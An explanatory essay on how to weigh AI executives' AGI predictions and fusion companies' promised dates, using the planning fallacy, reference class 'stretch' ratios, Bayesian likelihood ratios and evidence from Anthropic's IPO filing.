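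Data could be another limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words and would grow by only half by 2030. Companies have found ways around this limit, such as AI-generated text, but these work less well for skills that people learn over months in a job and rarely write down. If AI meets an obstacle like fusion's, it could well be in learning these skills, because each trial would be slow and the next improvement would require more than a larger computer.

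### Self-driving cars may be a better comparison

Self-driving cars are in some ways a stronger precedent for sceptics than fusion is. Their developers had plenty of money, could update their software quickly and sold driver-assistance features along the way, so the main excuses for fusion's delays don't apply, yet the cars were still late. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none by the end of that year.

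But self-driving cars did arrive. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, and by 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Whether self-driving cars were late depends on the milestone. A car that could drive itself in one district came years before one that could drive anywhere, and AI could similarly master some occupations long before others.

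Much of the delay in self-driving cars came from the difficulty of making them reliable. A car that makes one serious mistake every thousand miles would make about one a month for the average American driver. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* recounts that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that he kept his expectations for AI grounded by thinking about self-driving cars. He said that "optimistic people who are working on the technology tend to underestimate the time" it takes.

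Mistakes are easier to fix in most office work than in driving. An AI can test its code, discard a bad draft or ask a colleague to check an answer, but a car can't undo a crash. So the self-driving record is a poor guide to when AI will automate programming. It is a better guide to when AGI will arrive under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because that definition covers every desk job, including those where a single mistake can be disastrous.

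## How much should a leader's announcement change a forecast?

When the head of an AI company announces AGI by 2030, a forecast should usually rise by only a few percentage points, because most such leaders would probably say the same even if AGI were further away. Evidence that is harder to produce without real progress, such as the findings of outside inspectors, should change a forecast much more. The examples calculate the difference using illustrative probabilities, which readers can replace with their own.

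### What leaders know

Leaders see new models months before the public does, and they control the budget. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, including at least $5.9 billion for training, research and internal work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If progress slows, the company's leaders can spend more on research.

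Anthropic's leaders also know how much computing power is coming, because the company buys it 12 to 18 months ahead. It has $70.7 billion of purchases and leases due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about four times its annualized computing bill in early 2026.

Leaders' inside knowledge is most useful for short-range forecasts. An unreleased model may show what customers will have in six months, and computing orders suggest how large the models of 2027 and 2028 can be. Neither shows whether a model several generations later will be able to do every desk job. A leader's forecast for next year therefore deserves more weight than their forecast for 2030.

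Companies also choose which inside information to publish, and when. In June 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic announced that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase (Fortune, 2026). The figure is useful, and only the company could have produced it, but outsiders can't tell which less impressive figures it kept private.

### Why their dates tend to be early

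*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as saying that AI companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Anthropic's share sale shows how much money can depend on expectations. On 10 November 2026 the company set a price range that would raise up to $64.4 billion for itself and existing shareholders who were selling. The top of the range would value Anthropic at about $1.02 trillion.

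Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the company's filing. At that pace, its valuation is about 15 times annual revenue, so investors are paying mostly for growth that hasn't happened yet. A forecast of AGI in two years supports that price much better than a forecast of 2045.

Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, made two months before the sale, is harder to explain as salesmanship. Kersting thinks warnings can also be marketing, because a company that calls its technology dangerous can present itself as the only safe operator. That may be true of some warnings, but if optimism and alarm both count as marketing, the theory fits anything a leader could say, and we can't use it to decide whom to believe.

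Leaders can also be sincere but unrepresentative of their field. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge University, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. Suppose 20 out of 100 equally skilled researchers expect AGI by 2030. If half of those 20 join AI companies but only a tenth of the other 80 do, the companies employ 10 optimists and 8 others. More than half of the companies' researchers expect AGI by 2030, although only a fifth of the field does.

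The same process makes universities look more sceptical. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield reported this in March 2025, well before AI's mathematical results of 2026, so the survey is now weak evidence about the technology, though it does show how far apart the two groups were.

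### How late do plans usually run?

A leader with no shares to sell would still probably name too early a date, because people expect their own project to go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing theses to predict when they would hand them in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days but took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by their best-estimate date. The students also gave a date that assumed everything would go as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by then. The true average delay was probably longer, because these figures leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

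In later experiments, the researchers asked people to describe their thoughts as they made a prediction. Most described how they would do the work and hardly mentioned how long similar work had taken them before. When they explained earlier delays, they tended to blame unusual events that seemed unlikely to happen again. ITER similarly blamed its latest delay partly on the pandemic and defective parts, though such causes can be real.

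*Backward planning* reviews research that has since found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, reports that 91.5% of them went over budget, over schedule or both. That figure doesn't show how many were late, because some may only have gone over budget.

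People often dismiss such records by saying that their own project is different. PMI (2026), a project managers' association, reports research that found that the claim "this project is unique" is the biggest single warning sign of a cost overrun. AGI developers have a better case than most for saying this, since nobody has built AGI before. But they still have to hire people, build data centres and fix faults, all of which can run late as they do on other projects.

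A prediction can be too early and still be informative. The students who predicted longer waits tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). So it makes more sense to lengthen a predicted wait than to ignore it. Companies' dates are probably less informative than the students' were, because the students had no need to impress investors.

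Forecasters can also add too much time. The forum post *Planning Fallacy* advises asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, and says such outsiders are often much more accurate than the planners. In one of Buehler's own experiments, however, observers were no more accurate than the people doing the work. Students predicted that they would finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days, and they took 6.8. Observers, most of whom knew how long each student's earlier work had taken, overestimated, predicting 8.5 days. The students missed by an average of 1.8 days and the observers by 2.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

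### Would the leader have said it anyway?

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and then hears a leader predict it. How much the forecaster should change that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the leader is to make this prediction if AGI is coming by 2030 than if it isn't.

Let *p* be the forecaster's probability before the announcement. Let *a* be the chance that the leader would say "by 2030" if it is true, and *b* the chance that the leader would say it if it is false. The likelihood ratio is *a*/*b*, and the new probability is

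*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.7. In 100 imaginary worlds that fit the forecaster's view, AGI arrives by 2030 in 30, and the leader predicts it in 27 of those. The leader also predicts it in 49 of the 70 worlds where it doesn't arrive by then. The announcement therefore occurs in 76 worlds, and AGI arrives in 27 of them, so the forecast rises from 30% to only about 36%.

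Suppose the forecaster instead sees evidence that would appear with probability 0.6 if AGI were coming by 2030 and 0.2 if it weren't. It appears in 18 of the 30 worlds with AGI and 14 of the 70 without, so the forecast rises from 30% to about 56%. This evidence is less likely than the announcement to appear if AGI is coming, but it is more informative because it would rarely appear otherwise.

| Forecast before | After a ratio of 1.3 (0.9 and 0.7) | After a ratio of 3 (0.6 and 0.2) | After a ratio of 10 (0.5 and 0.05) |
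|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9% | 18% | 43% |
| 30% | 36% | 56% | 81% |
| 50% | 56% | 75% | 91% |

A leader's silence would change the forecast more than a prediction would. In the first example, the leader stays silent in 3 of the 30 worlds with AGI and 21 of the 70 without it, so silence would cut the forecast from 30% to 12.5% (3 of 24). Admissions that hurt a company deserve extra weight for the same reason. Helion's public affairs director had little to gain by saying that its first plant would not reach full power in 2028.

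Several leaders making the same prediction provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Five independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, would raise a forecast from 30% to 60%. But the leaders follow the same research and compete for the same investors, so after hearing one of them, a forecaster should already expect the others to agree. A leader who changes position provides more information than one who repeats a familiar date.

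### Stretching a promised date

Forecasters can also correct a promise by measuring how far similar promises slipped. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the full method, reference class forecasting. A forecaster collects similar projects, works out how their outcomes varied, and compares the new project with them. For dates, the simplest version divides the time a project took by the time its planners promised, a ratio that can be called the stretch.

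In November 2021 Helion promised net electricity in 2024, at most 3.1 years away. By early December 2026 more than five years had passed without it, at least 1.6 times as long as promised. In May 2023 Helion promised electricity from its first power plant by 2028, about 5.6 years away. Multiplying that by 1.6 gives about nine years, which moves the date to about 2032.

The result depends on the starting date. If Helion's current promise is treated as a new one, made in December 2026, the remaining 2.1 years stretch to 3.3 and the plant starts producing in spring 2030. Counting from 2023 is more consistent, because it measures both promises from when Helion first made them. The delay is also still growing. If Helion achieves net electricity at the end of 2027, it will have taken about twice as long as promised, and applying that ratio to the plant would move it to 2034.

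One company's delay is weak evidence, because it could reflect either a habit of optimism or a single piece of bad luck. The 2021 promise was also for a prototype, while the later one is for a power plant. Comparing the delay with other projects helps a little. Buehler and colleagues give the three construction projects below as examples.

| Promise | Promised wait | Actual wait | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
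| Canada's transcontinental railway (1871) | 10 years | 14 years | 1.4 |
| SPARC, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' test machine (2021) | 4 years | 6 years, on the current plan | 1.5 |
| Students' theses | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 |
| Helion's net electricity (2021) | 3.1 years | Over 5 years so far | At least 1.6 |
| Sydney Opera House (1957) | 6 years | 16 years | 2.7 |
| Retractable roof on Montreal's Olympic stadium (1969) | 7 years | 20 years | 2.9 |
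| AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code (2025) | 4.5 months | 9 to 15 months, as Redwood Research forecast | 2 to 3.3 |

The opera house and the stadium are famous for going so badly, so they make delays look worse than they usually are. The last row, on the other hand, may make Amodei's prediction look better than it was. Fifteen months after he made it, Anthropic said only that the share was above 80%.

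The correction can also mislead when progress speeds up. Suppose a leader promises AGI in four years, and a stretch of 1.6 turns that into 6.4 years. If the pace of progress doubles after the first year, the remaining 5.4 years of work take 2.7 years, and AGI arrives after 3.7 years, slightly sooner than the leader promised. A forecaster who expects AI to accelerate its own development should use a smaller stretch, unless the leader's date already assumes the same acceleration.

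Some AI milestones, such as the mathematics results of 2026, came earlier than most forecasters expected, so lengthening those forecasts to match Helion's delays would have made them less accurate.

### Definitions, milestones and wording

A forecaster should choose a definition of AGI before considering any evidence. The same person could reasonably give OpenAI's definition an 80% chance of being met by 2030 and the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter one a 20% chance. A forecaster who changes definitions halfway through will count evidence for the easier claim as support for the harder one.

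Big promises usually depend on several milestones, and the chance of reaching all of them can be much lower than the chance of reaching any one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2028. If that happens, the forecaster sees a 60% chance that AI can do every desk job by the end of 2030, and if it can, an 80% chance that a company is selling it within the Institute's cost limit by then. The chance of all three is 24% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8).

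The forecaster has to estimate each probability assuming that the earlier milestones have happened. Forgetting this usually makes the answer too low, because a company that has solved one hard problem is more likely to solve the next. The forecaster also has to add the probability of any route that skips a milestone. If AGI had a 4% chance of arriving on time without automated research, the total would rise to 26%. Splitting a plan into ever more steps can make almost anything look impossible, since even ten steps with an 80% chance each give a total of only 11%.

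Companies rarely announce that they have weakened a promise, so it helps to save the original wording. Neuhauser found some of Helion's changes by comparing its website with a copy archived in December 2025, in which Helion still said the plant would produce at least 50 megawatts after an initial build-up. Rewording is also evidence that a company doubts it will meet a target, because a company that expects to meet one has little reason to remove it.

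Independent forecasts need correcting too. The expert panel's answers in spring 2026 imply a chance of just under 7% that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. If the panel misjudged AGI by as much as it misjudged time horizons, its predicted waits for AGI should be cut by about half. The end of 2030 was about four and a half years away when the panel answered, so the chance of AGI by that date would rise to the panel's figure for nine years ahead, roughly 13%. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the panel's error about time horizons carries over to AGI.

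### Commitments that cost something

A leader who gives a date in an interview loses little if the prediction is wrong. A company with a weak case is less likely to offer contracts with penalties, detailed published data or access for outside inspectors, because these can all lose it money or embarrass it.

Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion on computing power, $451.6 billion of it before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Much of this spending is probably hard to cancel. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of an earlier plan, worth at least $518 billion, even if it didn't use the computing power. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103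 billion a year once the equipment arrives, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace.

Anthropic clearly expects demand for AI to keep growing fast, but that doesn't require AGI. A company might sign such contracts with probability 0.9 if it was going to build AGI by 2030, and 0.6 if it was only going to build very profitable software. That ratio of 1.5 would raise a forecast from 30% to 39%. New investors would also bear much of the loss if the bet failed.

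Statements in a share-sale filing deserve more weight than interviews, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic warns in an updated version that it may soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress".

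But such warnings are partly legal protection. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks fill nearly a third of the original 335-page filing, and that long lists of them are common when companies go public. A company loses very little by warning about something unlikely, but may end up in court if it leaves out a real danger. The filing also states that Anthropic had not found any current model to be over the threshold, which is more useful because it rules something out, at least provisionally.

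Published data are better still when outsiders can check them. For example, a serious mistake in Commonwealth Fusion Systems' peer-reviewed papers on its planned power plant would be public and embarrassing. Giving inspectors access can be even more informative, but how much others learn depends on what the company lets them publish, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed.

### Testing an AGI claim

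In October 2026 Hassabis predicted AGI in two to three years, or by October 2029 at the latest. His definition has no agreed test, so a forecaster could instead ask whether an AI will meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition by the end of 2030. That deadline is 14 months later than Hassabis's, but the institute's definition adds a limit on cost.

The panel's corrected figure of 13% is a reasonable starting point. Hassabis gave a later range in December 2025, when he had much the same incentives, so his new date is stronger evidence than a repeat of that range would be. But news outlets disagree about his earlier forecasts, so it isn't clear how far he moved. If the probability that he would make this statement is 0.6 when it is true and 0.4 when it is false, the forecast rises from 13% to 18%.

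METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed came out after the panel's survey. If such a finding had a 0.6 chance of appearing with AGI on the way by 2030 and a 0.2 chance otherwise, it would raise the forecast from 18% to 40%. The 40% probably counts some evidence twice, because Hassabis and METR are both reacting to the same recent progress in AI. Ignoring Hassabis entirely gives 31%. A forecaster who also suspects that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals might use a ratio of 2 for METR's finding instead of 3, which lowers the 31% to 23%.

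In every version, METR's inspection changes the forecast more than Hassabis's announcement does. The panel was asked what will happen, so its figure already includes the chance that governments or companies slow AI development. The forecaster shouldn't lower the forecast again for that reason.

As a rough check, multiplying two to three years by the stretch of 1.6 puts AGI between the start of 2030 and the middle of 2031, a range that includes the deadline. If AI research is accelerating, that range may be too late.

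### Testing a fusion claim

UA.News reported in October 2026 that Helion still aims to supply Microsoft with electricity through the grid by 2028. Its contract apparently requires only that the plant be connected and operating by the end of 2028. A clearer test is whether the plant delivers more electricity to the grid than it draws over a full month before the end of that year.

None of the four companies on Daniel Jassby's list, which includes Helion, delivered the commercial power it had promised by 2024. A simple rule for small samples is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which changes the success rate from zero out of four to one out of six, or 17%. Other companies might do better, since Jassby picked the ones he considered the worst offenders.

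Helion's stated aim should hardly change this figure, because the company has a contract with that date and would say much the same whether or not it was on schedule.

The lack of a result from Polaris, Helion's prototype, is more informative. A company that raises money from investors would probably announce a surplus of electricity as soon as it had one. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Helion would have nothing to announce by now if the plant were going to succeed by 2028, and a 90% chance otherwise. The forecast then falls from 17% to 8%. Suppose also that the chance of Helion rewording its website was 30% if the plant were going to succeed by 2028, and 70% otherwise. The rewording then cuts the forecast to 4%. The missing result and the rewording may both be signs of the same delay, in which case 4% is too low.

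Multiplying the probabilities of the milestones gives a similar answer. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that the plant starts running by the end of 2028. If it does, there might be a 20% chance that it can produce a surplus, and then a 50% chance that it delivers one for a month before the deadline. The combined probability is 6%.

The penalties in the Microsoft contract don't add much to that figure. Deadlines do affect behaviour. In a survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their projects later than they expected, but about three-quarters on the day of the deadline. The penalties therefore make Helion more likely to do what the contract requires. But if Helion only has to connect the plant and switch it on, it could avoid the penalties without selling any surplus electricity.

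A measured energy surplus from Polaris, with data that outside physicists had checked, would change the forecast far more than another promise. Suppose Helion had an 80% chance of publishing such a result by the end of 2027 if the plant was going to succeed on time, and a 5% chance if it wasn't. The result would then raise the forecast from 6% to about 50%.
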